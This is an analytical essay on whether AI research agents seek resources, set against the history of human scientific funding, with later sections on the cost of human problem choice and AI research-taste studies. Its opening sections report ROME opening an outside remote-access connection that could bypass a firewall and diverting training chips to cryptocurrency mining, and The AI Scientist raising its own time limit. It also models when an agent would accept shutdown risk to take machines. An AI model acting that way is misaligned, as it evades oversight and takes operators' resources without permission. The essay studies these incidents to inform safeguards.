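*Let It Flow* (2025), a preprint from Alibaba, is mainly about building ROME, a language model for long tasks that require tools, such as repairing software. ROME was trained partly through reinforcement learning. It didn't choose its tasks. A typical programming task came with a written request, a prepared computing environment and tests that checked ROME's work. *Let It Flow* doesn't identify the tasks on which the incidents occurred, but it reports that the behaviour was neither requested nor needed to complete them.

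Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused the violations.

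In the most striking case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It also diverted chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. The account doesn't include how much computing power it diverted, who would have received the money, or any quotes from the agent's reasoning. The first warning came from the firewall, so a team that watched only the agent's training scores might have missed the problem.

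The researchers then searched the logs for other unsafe behaviour and sorted it into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set boundaries, and behaviour that people couldn't reliably interpret or audit. They created new training tasks with hidden hazards. In a code-editing task, for example, changing protected system files might look like a convenient shortcut. They also generated examples of an agent completing such tasks safely, for use in later training. The account describes the purpose of this training but no test of whether the mining would have returned without it.

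### Why the agents did it

These cases show that an agent doesn't need its own research agenda to take resources. ROME's tasks all came from people or software. The AI Scientist had chosen its hypothesis, but it tried to change the limit while getting a single experiment to run, and it could have done the same with an assigned hypothesis. The cases don't show whether having an agenda makes such behaviour more likely. Testing that would require comparing how often agents take resources with and without an agenda, and neither team reports a rate.

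The best explanation for The AI Scientist's behavior is that its limit was poorly stated. Lu told The Stack that the prompts never mentioned the two-hour limit and that the model was "just trying to debug issues". When an experiment ran out of time, the system sent the error back to the model to fix, so the model could learn that a limit existed. But an error message doesn't show whether a limit is a rule or just a setting that is too low. Human programmers often deal with a time-out by raising the limit, so a model trained on their code might well do the same. The developers later described the edits as "sneaky" in Dharna and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with Lu's statement, since an agent can't knowingly evade a rule that nobody has told it about.

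Extra time was also instrumentally useful to The AI Scientist, because it would have helped an experiment finish. But the system needed no foresight to seek more time, since the time limit had just stopped the experiment. There is little sign that it could plan far ahead. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the system failed to run five of twelve ideas because of coding errors and often cycled through faulty versions of the same program.

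The term "reward hacking" fits less well. The AI Scientist used existing language models and wasn't being trained as it worked, so extending the limit couldn't earn it a reward. The edit resembles reward hacking only in that it would have let the experiment finish while defeating the purpose of the limit, which was to save computing time.

An unclear limit explains much less about ROME. Even if nobody had told it not to mine cryptocurrency, that wouldn't explain why it started. Mining uses chips without helping to repair software or helping a program pass its tests, so it is unlikely to be reward hacking.

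Mining would be an instrumental goal only if it served some other goal of ROME's. It looks like one because money is useful for almost any goal, and *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects". But the account mentions no way for ROME to spend the money or keep it for a later task. If ROME was planning, its goal must have extended beyond the task it was working on. ROME's reasoning just before it began mining, or the destination of the money, could provide evidence of such a goal.

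Imitation is a more plausible explanation. Alibaba's researchers trained ROME on code from about a million public repositories and based some of its tasks on developers' discussions of system administration. This material probably includes mining software and descriptions of people running it on other people's servers. A model with a command line and access to powerful chips might reproduce that behaviour without wanting the money. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the behaviour by accident, because it often reinforces everything an agent did in a successful attempt, including steps that didn't help. LawZero similarly attributes the incident to imitation of human goals followed by reinforcement learning.

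The mining might also have come from the task materials. If a public repository contained a hidden mining program, ROME could have started it while trying to run the repository's code, and the logs would still show that the agent had started the mining. According to the preprint, no prompt asked for mining, but that doesn't rule out something hidden in the files. The researchers took this kind of risk seriously enough to include malicious files in their new safety tasks.

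### Would an open budget help?

The AI Scientist had no authorised way to get more time for an experiment. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a research agent that has one. The agent runs studies with human participants and sets its own time limit when it executes code, up to a fixed ceiling, so it can give a complicated statistical analysis more time without breaking a rule. Changing the limit from two hours to four would be an ordinary decision for this agent if the ceiling were at least four hours.

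Tomašev and colleagues go much further, proposing an economy in which AI agents and human scientists trade for scarce resources. Software could enforce the agents' contracts and keep reputations that others can verify. A market would put a price on data and on failed experiments, since knowing about failures saves others from repeating them. They also want the system to track who is accountable and liable. Such records could make unauthorised use easier to detect, because an operator could look for computing power that had been used but not paid for.

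An open budget could reduce an AI's incentive to take resources, as the earlier example of the planner with ten steps shows. If its operators gave it more machines at the start, taking another without permission would still use one step and risk an immediate shutdown.

| Machines it starts with | Experiments using only those | Experiments if it takes one more | Highest risk of shutdown worth accepting |
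|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 44% |
| 2 | 20 | 27 | 26% |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 17% |
| 5 | 50 | 54 | 7% |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | None |

A planner with more machines has more to lose from a shutdown and gains relatively less from one extra machine. An authorised way to obtain a machine also reduces the incentive to take one. If the planner with one machine could rent another and complete 16 experiments after paying the fee, taking the machine instead would add only two more, which would be worthwhile only if the risk of shutdown were below about 11%.

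These results depend on the planner taking only one machine, however many it already has. If a larger budget also gave it more accounts, money and contacts, it might be able to take more. A planner that could double its machines in one step would accept a 44% risk of shutdown whether it started with one machine or a hundred, so a larger budget would let it take more machines without making it less willing to risk shutdown.

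A budget that grows with success could strengthen an agent's motive to acquire resources. If each project earned an agent enough to buy 10% more computing power for the next, it would have about 2.6 times its original capacity after ten projects and nearly 11 times after 25, without needing to break any rules. Developers who trained agents to do well in such a market would also be rewarding them for acquiring resources, whereas mining did nothing for ROME's test results. And because agents could use savings from one project in the next, they would have reason to plan beyond their current project.

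Tomašev and colleagues call for deliberate market design and safeguards against malicious use, and they treat AI self-improvement as a security risk, alongside biosecurity. They also warn that some agents may collude at the expense of the rest. The risk from resource seeking depends largely on what agents may buy. Time on a microscope helps an agent answer a particular question, while computing power could let it run more copies of itself and compete for everything else on sale. An operator could allow purchases of microscope time automatically and require human approval for purchases of computing power.

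Even a fixed budget can encourage an agent to use more than it needs. In Yamada and colleagues' system, the last two of the four experimental stages end only when the computing budget runs out. If experiments in the third stage take much less than the time allowed, the system suggests making them more complex. There is a scientific reason to use the whole budget, since Lu and colleagues found that an automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system had more computing power. But an agent that learns to treat its budget as a target has no reason to return what it doesn't need. Operators could let it stop early without penalty and cancel any unused budget at the end of each project, so that it couldn't build up a reserve.

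## Human scientists: how freedom to choose problems goes with the pursuit of funds

Until recently, only people chose their own research questions and pursued them for years, and most of them also had to find the money. Their record is the best available evidence of how choosing their own problems affects how strongly researchers seek resources, although people bring ambitions to research that an AI may not have.

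### The cycle of credit

In 1975 the French philosopher Bruno Latour began nearly two years of observing hormone researchers at the Salk Institute in San Diego. In *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described a "cycle of credit" that keeps such scientists' work going. A laboratory publishes results, which earn it a reputation. This helps it win grants, which pay for the staff and instruments that produce more results.

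Credit here includes both reward for finished work and credibility that a scientist can invest in the next project, much as a company reinvests its profits. Hessels and colleagues, who study how research groups build up credibility, describe the model as quasi-economic.

A scientist who spends a grant and produces nothing will find the next one harder to win, and one who stops applying may soon have no laboratory. Scientists therefore have reason to keep seeking funds even if they don't care about money. According to the argument about instrumental goals, AI would have a similar reason to seek resources. But the cycle depends on institutions as well as the scientist's goals, because funders give money for limited periods and judge applicants by their records. A scientist with a guaranteed budget for life could choose questions freely without applying for another grant.

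### Ernest Lawrence's cyclotrons

The physicist Ernest Lawrence is an extreme example. At the University of California, Berkeley, he invented the cyclotron, in which a magnet bends charged particles into a spiral while an electric field pushes them forward twice on each turn. Physicists fire the particles at atomic nuclei to study the reactions, and faster particles can cause more kinds of reactions. In a magnetic field of a given strength, doubling the width of the spiral quadruples the particles' energy. But a magnet twice as large in every direction contains eight times as much metal, so each step up in energy tends to cost more than the last.

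Particles in the first working cyclotron travelled only 4.5 centimetres from the centre. The machine's success earned Lawrence $500 from the National Research Council in 1931 towards a more useful one, according to Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science*. Five larger cyclotrons followed over the next 15 years.

| Cyclotron | First beam | Energy (million electronvolts) | Money and patrons |
|---|---|---|---|
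| 11-inch | January 1932 | 1.2 | The $500 grant |
| 27-inch | December 1932 | 4.8 | A disused 80-ton magnet from a telegraph company; $5,000 from the Research Corporation and $2,500 from the Chemical Foundation to move and equip it; building and power from the university |
| 37-inch | September 1937 | 8 | An enlargement of the 27-inch machine, which Lawrence had wanted since 1932 but couldn't afford |
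| 60-inch | June 1939 | 16 | A $68,000 pledge from the Chemical Foundation; a building from a university regent; further money from the Rockefeller Foundation and a federal cancer council |
| 184-inch | November 1946 | 195 | At least $1.2 million in grants, mostly from the Rockefeller Foundation; $170,000 from the US Army's atomic bomb project to finish it |

Accounts of the grants for the last machine differ. Berkeley Lab's *Deflecting Physics for War* puts the Rockefeller pledge alone at $1.4 million, while the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron* gives a total of $1,225,000. Even the lower figure is about 160 times the cash Lawrence raised nine years earlier to move and equip the 27-inch machine's magnet, while the energy rose about 40-fold.

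Lawrence raised $550,000 for equipment and expenses between 1931 and 1940, much of it during the Great Depression, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Rad Lab*. He was usually planning the next machine before the current one worked. His reputation helped him in the way Latour and Woolgar describe. He won the Nobel Prize in 1939 and, as Preuss recounts in *Forging a National Laboratory System in a Time of Peril*, used the ceremony to promote the 184-inch cyclotron, for which his cost estimates started at $750,000 and kept rising.

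The search for funds also shaped what the laboratory studied. Charities gave far more to medicine than to physics, so Lawrence promoted the cyclotron as a source of radioactive isotopes for treating cancer and tracing chemicals through the body. In 1935 he told the physicist Niels Bohr that one reason for the biological work was that "it is much easier to get funds for medical research". He also believed in the medicine, and in 1937 he brought his mother to San Francisco for radiation treatment. But Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* describes how, by that summer, the laboratory was running its cyclotron around the clock, mainly to supply biologists.

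All this equipment produced fewer discoveries than it might have. In April 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with protons that had about an eighth of the energy available at Berkeley, where Lawrence's group lacked suitable detectors. In 1934 Frédéric Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie discovered artificial radioactivity in Paris. The Berkeley cyclotron had already been producing it, and Lawrence's group reproduced the result within half an hour of reading about it. The American Institute of Physics' *Big Science* attributes the missed discoveries to the drive for bigger machines, which took attention away from the particles and the means of detecting them. Berkeley Lab's history is less critical, noting that laboratories that neglected their cyclotrons found that they constantly needed repair, and that Berkeley did at least as well as other accelerator laboratories.

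In the earlier example, a second machine nearly doubled the number of experiments the planner could run. Lawrence's case complicates that example, because his machines took up much of the time his staff could have spent on experiments. Acquiring equipment had become a project in its own right, and he had no reliable way to tell when it had stopped helping the physics.

His demands also grew with what he could get. In 1944 he expected to run the laboratory after the war on $85,000 a year. The next year, once he knew the government was likely to keep paying for nuclear science, he offered to accept $7 million to $10 million for the first year, according to Berkeley Lab's *Demobilized Physics*. The American Institute of Physics' *Cold War Science* reports lower figures: $1 million in May 1945 and $3 million by December. By either account, his planned budget rose at least 35-fold in about a year.

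Each machine also produced results that seemed to require a larger one. In 1948 the 184-inch cyclotron made pions, particles that physicists had previously found only in cosmic rays. Berkeley's physicists met colleagues from the new Brookhaven laboratory in New York, and they agreed that answering the questions this result raised would require an accelerator many times more powerful. Lawrence also wanted a bigger machine because he was anxious about a rival under construction in Birmingham, England. The government agreed to pay for Berkeley's next accelerator, whose cost Time put at $9 million. The scientific need and the rivalry were both reasons to build a bigger machine, so we can't tell from the decision how much each contributed.

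Lawrence isn't representative of scientists in general, because historians remember him for how much his laboratory grew. But his case shows that the cycle can drive demands up for decades when the aim, here higher energy, has no upper limit.

### Freedom, pay and the price of changing direction

Scientists seem to accept lower pay for more freedom, which suggests that money is not their main motive. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person because better scientists may be offered both more freedom and more pay, which would hide any trade-off between them. Companies that let their researchers publish offered 25% less on average. The gap also appeared when only non-academic jobs were compared.

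Stern treats publication as part of a wider arrangement in which companies let researchers pursue their own agendas. Some of the discount may be an investment, since published work builds the reputation a scientist needs for a later job or grant. Either way, the biologists gave up personal income for something they valued more. A scientist who cares little for personal income may still pursue research funds hard, as Lawrence did.

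Scientists don't always change topics to follow research money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, sometimes offers grants for work on a particular disease or method. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied which scientists responded to such offers and how far the topics were from their earlier work. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in topic, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies initial funding of about $330,000 a year.

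Several things could make scientists so hard to move to a new subject. They have spent years learning one subject, their equipment suits it, and their reputation may count for less in another. Some also care about the question they are studying. The published study suggests that paying them to switch may still be worthwhile, because the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive.

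Secure funding seems to reduce the pressure to hurry. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how they would respond to hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Both larger and longer grants made researchers put less weight on speed. Myers and Tham infer that a significant amount of the racing in science is for resources. Longer grants also made researchers more willing to take risks, but only among tenured professors, who couldn't easily lose their jobs over a failed project. Researchers may behave differently with real grants.

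Evidence from real grants points the same way. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of life scientists. One had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives its investigators several years of freedom and tolerates early failure. The other had NIH grants with short review cycles, results specified in advance and little chance of renewal after failure. The study weighted the NIH group to resemble the Hughes group in earlier achievements, then compared how each group's work changed. The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved more often into new lines of research.

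The weighting can't correct for promise that Hughes noticed but that is missing from the data. The two groups' funding also differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of freedom to choose problems from the effects of time or tolerance of failure. Still, it suggests that free choice need not go with fund-seeking, since the Hughes investigators had more freedom than the NIH group and, for several years at a time, less need to pursue money. In most universities, freedom and fund-seeking go together because scientists must raise the funds for whatever they choose to study. A funder can separate them by providing a secure budget and letting scientists choose their own questions.

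### How funders keep some control

Economists describe a funder as a principal, who pays for work, and a scientist as an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. This relationship is difficult because the two want somewhat different things and the agent knows more. A medical charity may want a treatment while the scientist wants to understand a protein, and the charity can't easily tell whether three years spent studying the protein are a necessary step or a detour.

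Funders handle this partly by making scientists compete. NIH spent about $30 billion a year on research when Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) examined how it awards grants in *NIH Peer Review*. Scientists submit proposals, but officials often lack the knowledge to judge them, so peer review leaves the decision to other scientists who understand the work and have no direct stake in the proposal. According to an interview in Statecraft, most of NIH's outside funding goes to specific researchers for specific projects, so applicants have to describe their question before they receive the money. When a grant ends, the funder can decline to renew it.

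Ethics committees review studies on people or animals before the work begins and can refuse permission however good the science is. Lawrence worked before such review was usual. He toured the country giving lectures to promote radioactive sodium as a medical treatment, though it never fulfilled his hopes. At these lectures, a volunteer drank some of the sodium and Lawrence tracked it through the volunteer's body.

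These controls work only while the principal stays independent of the agent, and Lawrence was good at winning over his principals. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over US nuclear research in 1947, its director of research opposed paying for accelerators. Lawrence took the commission's chairman on a four-day trip to the mountains, then arranged a policy meeting at a private retreat, after which the director gave way. That October the commission set aside $15 million for accelerators. A Berkeley chemist later became the commission's director of research. Lawrence broke no rules, and the commissioners also had their own reasons to support basic physics.

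### When the scientist should choose

Principals don't always gain from more control. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) modelled when scientists should choose their own projects in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. In their model, a product such as a new drug requires success at a series of stages. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that may interest the scientist more but doesn't advance the product.

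A free scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α and works for a basic wage R. A scientist under a manager's direction always follows the practical strategy, but demands extra pay for the chance of having to do disliked work. If z is the cost to the scientist of doing such work, the wage rises to R + (1 − α)z. Let V stand for the value of success at a given stage. The expected payoffs are:

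- scientist chooses: αpV − R
- manager chooses: pV − R − (1 − α)z

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − α)(pV − z). The manager should therefore have control only if pV, the expected value of success, is greater than z, the scientist's loss from giving up the choice.

Suppose a drug is worth $1 million after four successful stages, each staffed by one scientist. Let p and α both be one half, R be $10,000 and z be $60,000. A free scientist then costs $10,000 and succeeds a quarter of the time, while a directed one costs $40,000 and succeeds half the time. Working backwards from the last stage gives these payoffs.

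| Stage | Value of success | Payoff if the scientist chooses | Payoff if the manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | $1,000,000 | $240,000 | $460,000 |
| 3 | $460,000 | $105,000 | $190,000 |
| 2 | $190,000 | $37,500 | $55,000 |
| 1 (first) | $55,000 | $3,750 | −$12,500 |

Success at each stage is worth the better payoff available at the next stage. Near the end, success is worth so much that the extra wages hardly matter, and the manager should direct the work. At the first stage, a company that insisted on control would lose money, but a university that let the scientist choose would gain slightly. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best to start with a manager in control and give the scientist freedom later.

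They also show that taking control too early can make success less likely. One of their examples has eight stages and allows several scientists at each. The best plan leaves the first three stages to free scientists and has a 7.8% chance of producing the product. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company pays a higher wage and so hires fewer scientists.

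The model depends heavily on that difference in wages. Aghion and colleagues cite Stern's results as evidence for it, but argue that these may understate the difference because Stern could only study people willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists might refuse to work under direction at any salary.

In an extension of the model, the alternative strategy sometimes opens a new line of research. A company may ignore this line, even if it would eventually be worth more than the product, because the early stages are unprofitable at company wages. Academic scientists would make some progress on both lines by following their own interests.

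### Which parts apply to an AI

An AI might not need compensation for giving up the freedom to choose its research. In the model, z would then be zero, and the manager should have control at every stage. If a directed researcher cost only $10,000, the first stage of the drug project would be worth $43,750 instead of $3,750. The company could also assign some copies of the AI to the new line of research. The model's case for leaving the choice to the scientist therefore mostly disappears, but only if the manager can recognise the practical strategy, as the model assumes. An AI that understood the problem much better than its manager would raise the separate question of which of them is the better judge.

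Much of what drives human scientists to seek resources needn't apply to an AI. It has no tenure to win or salary to protect, and its developers needn't give it a rival. If much of the racing in science is for resources, as Myers and Tham infer, an operator could remove that pressure by fixing the AI's budget in advance. Bengio and colleagues based Scientist AI on an idealised scientist without such ambitions. But a budget that grew with each success would put an AI in a cycle of credit even if it didn't care about reputation.

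The need for equipment does carry over to AI. Before accelerators, physicists relied on natural sources such as radium. A gram of radium emits 37 billion alpha particles a second, but only about one in 100,000 changes a nucleus, too few for chemists to separate and examine the products. An AI studying the same reactions in 1930 would have needed a stronger source, just as Lawrence did. The amount of equipment would have depended on the question, since Cockcroft and Walton split lithium with far less energy than Berkeley had. The pion result suggests how a long programme could keep needing more equipment, if each answer led to a question that couldn't be answered with the existing machine.

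Language models might also pick up human habits. Their training text includes histories of laboratories like Lawrence's and many scientists' complaints about funding, and a model that imitated this writing could request a bigger budget because scientists usually do. This conjecture has little support so far. The agents that Szeider and Fujimura studied had also learned from human writing, and they almost never sought more than they had. Imitation may explain why ROME mined cryptocurrency, but it would have been imitating miners rather than scientists.

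An AI can also change subject more easily than a human scientist. Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly, whereas Fujimura's agents proposed questions in nine fields and had no earlier career to abandon. People could therefore redirect an AI with a one-sentence instruction, unless its research programme depended on specialised equipment. But attachment to a subject also limits how far human scientists will go for funds. Without that attachment, an AI that wanted resources could move to whatever topic attracted the most money.

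The controls on scientists would need similar adjustment. Competitive grants work partly because proposals take effort to write and a poor record harms the applicant's career. An AI could write thousands of proposals and would have no career to lose. Ethics review and separate control of the money don't depend on the applicant's concern for a career, so they could apply to an AI with less change. But they do depend on the people in charge being hard to persuade, which may be more difficult with an AI than it was for the commissioners who dealt with Lawrence, a single persuasive physicist with other work to do.

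## What it costs to keep people choosing the problems

Grant committees and ethics boards can take months to reach a decision, and an AI that does a year's research in a few days would spend most of its time waiting for them. Delay is the most obvious drawback of leaving the choice of problems to people. People may also choose worse problems than an AI would, and some good questions may never occur to them. Simple arithmetic gives a reasonable estimate of the delay. There is some evidence about whether people or AIs choose better problems, but very little about the questions people miss.

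### How much delay

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend five of them choosing the problem. If AI does the other 95 days' work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.95 days and the whole project takes 5.95. The project is then about 17 times faster instead of 100, because choosing now takes up 84% of the time. In general, if choosing takes a share h of each research cycle and AI speeds up the rest s times, the overall gain is:

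gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, for programs that they can only partly speed up. However fast the AI becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/h, where h is the human share. If choosing takes 20 of the 100 days, the gain is only about 5. Raising s from 100 to 1,000 lifts the gain only from 16.8 to 19.6 when the human share is 5%, and from 4.8 to 5.0 when it is 20%.

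The share h measures elapsed time, not how much effort people make. If a committee needs an hour to pick a problem but meets once a week, the AI may wait most of a week for that hour. A laboratory could reduce the delay without giving up any control by having the committee meet more often or choose the next problem while the AI is still working on the current one.

Human choice also slows research less when one choice starts many projects. If somebody spends five days picking a topic on which AI can run 100 separate projects in parallel, all 100 results arrive after 5.95 days. The machines still stand idle for the first five days, but fewer machines could complete the same projects with much less total idle time. A single machine running the projects one at a time would finish all 100 in 100 days, including the five days of choosing. It would average one project a day, the same rate as if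 the AI had made every choice itself, 100 times faster than people do.

With n projects for each choice, the gain for one machine is 1 / (h/n + (1 − h)/s). The table shows this gain when s is 100.

| Share of the original cycle spent choosing | 1 project per choice | 10 projects per choice | 100 projects per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times faster | 92 | 100 |
| 5% | 17 | 69 | 100 |
| 20% | 5 | 36 | 100 |

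These figures hold only if one choice covers all the projects and no project has to wait for another's result. Projects often do have to wait. Berkeley's physicists, for example, had no reason to plan experiments on artificial pions until the 184-inch cyclotron had made some. If each of ten questions depends on the answer to the one before, and a person takes five days to choose each, the series takes about 60 days. An AI that chose 100 times faster would finish it in about ten days.

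Human choice also causes little delay where the research itself is slow. If cells still take as long to grow, so that AI can only double the speed of a biology project, leaving people a share of the work that took 5% of the original time reduces the speedup from 2 times to 1.9 times. The delay is worst in fields where experiments run on computers and each question depends on the last answer, as in much of AI research.

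### OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems

Mathematics is near the end of the table where people can most easily keep choosing the problems, because it has long lists of separate problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Each result took, on average, the computing power of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive way of running a chatbot query, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

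In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

People chose the problems, but this need not have delayed the model. One person spending ten minutes on each problem would have taken about four months to compile the list, before the model started. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, 1,000 copies of the model could have gone through the whole list in 12 hours.

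Mathematicians had chosen most of the problems long before. An open problem is usually a question that one mathematician thought worth writing down and others failed to answer, sometimes for decades. OpenAI could draw on this list of human choices without waiting for anyone. It had already done so in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

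Mathematicians took a century or more to build up the stock of unsolved problems, but it could run low after a handful of new models. The October model made progress on 9% of the problems it received, which left more than 3,600. The best-known problems are going faster. Leech and colleagues found that the results included 90 of the 500 problems on a list that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If each new model solved another 90, five more models would finish the list. If each solved 18% of whatever remained, the 410 problems left would halve after three or four models and fall to about 56 after ten. Neither calculation is a forecast, since the remaining problems are probably harder and later models will be better.

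Answers also add to the stock of open questions. One of the October papers rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, in a wide region that nobody had been able to exclude before. Four other papers in the release cite it, and Leech and colleagues already point to a follow-up. But a new question has no record of experts who tried it and thought it mattered. A person or an AI has to judge whether it is worth pursuing, and if a person does, the delay returns.

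Few other sciences have a comparable stock of precisely stated open problems. Theoretical computer science does, since its problems are as exact as those of mathematics and a proof can settle them. Biology has plenty of famous questions, such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, but an AI can't settle them by thinking for three hours. A scientist has to break such a question into testable hypotheses, and each hypothesis is a new choice. There may be no list of questions at all for a subject nobody has explored, such as a stretch of DNA that nobody has looked at.

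### Do people choose better?

Having people choose more slowly could still be worthwhile if they chose better projects. If people's choosing takes up 5% of the original cycle and each choice starts one project, an AI that chose for itself would finish about six times as many projects, so the projects people chose would have to be about six times as valuable on average. If each choice started ten projects, they would need to be only 45% more valuable, and with 100 projects per choice they would not need to be more valuable.

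The LessWrong post *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is like deciding what mountain to climb, and tactical taste, which is like deciding how to climb it. Choosing problems requires strategic taste, but the two most informative recent comparisons with human experts both tested tactical taste, and their results appear to contradict each other.

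The first is TasteVal, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempts. Sherburn and co-author Oliver Jaffe gave each task a goal, some data and a program that scored the results. A coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI advice on what to try. If the best expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would reach it in about 17. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

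The result is less complete than that ratio suggests. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, though this apparently didn't change the comparison much, since the ratio on the remaining seven was 2.25. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. Neither side was very original. An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' submissions by how much they owed to published work and found no component that was new to the literature, either in those or in the experts' submissions.

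The models also depended on the score. For four of the tasks, Sherburn and Jaffe withheld the scoring program and the data that the models normally used to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so their results might have dropped too.

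The second comparison went much worse for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations". They found researchers who had written but not yet published a paper, gave an agent the paper's central question, and asked the researchers to grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The two papers were about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

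Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer environments and ran hundreds of experiments without engineering help. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the researchers' own first ideas. Then they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to build a detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

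They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. This is the opposite of resource seeking, but it looks more like poor planning than restraint. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for the final experiments and the writing.

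The designs of the two studies explain much of the difference in their results.

| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | The benchmark's designers | The researchers who had written the papers |
| What the agent had to produce | The highest possible score | A paper that answered the question |
| How the agent could judge its progress | A reliable score for each submission | AI reviews of its drafts |
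| Who did the engineering | A separate coding agent | The agent itself |
| Who judged the result | A scoring program | The researchers who had written the papers |
| Size | 8 tasks, with 6 runs per task for each model | 2 papers, with 1 main run each and 1 repeat with another model |

The agents in the two studies ran on different models, but that can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8, which failed on both papers, had an efficiency of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best human attempts. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering well, but they had no score to guide them. They had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question and when the answer was good enough, and they were bad at both. If this holds more widely, people who want useful results from an AI may have to define success as well as choose the question, which would take more of their time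 and increase h.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The result is already becoming dated, since Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient on TasteVal as Opus 4.8, so a repeat might go better.

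In both studies, however, people had supplied the question. Few studies let the AI choose, partly because it is then hard to tell why a paper is weak. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of how agents handle open scientific problems, points out that the cause may be a poor idea, poor execution or both. TASTE avoids this difficulty by comparing proposals that nobody has carried out, so it can't show which would have succeeded. Anthropic's comparisons of directed and undirected agents kept the problem fixed and varied only the starting point.

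There is fair evidence that the best models can now choose experiments as well as experts when a score guides them, but hardly any evidence that they choose better questions. A more direct test would give one agent a mixture of questions, half from experts and half from an AI, and ask other experts to judge the value of the answers without knowing who wrote each question. The agent's weaknesses would affect both halves, so a clear difference in value would have to come mostly from the questions.

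### Questions that no person would ask

The remaining drawback is the hardest to estimate, because there is no record of the questions that nobody asks. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes what looks at first like an example. It credits the discovery to the company's AI, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

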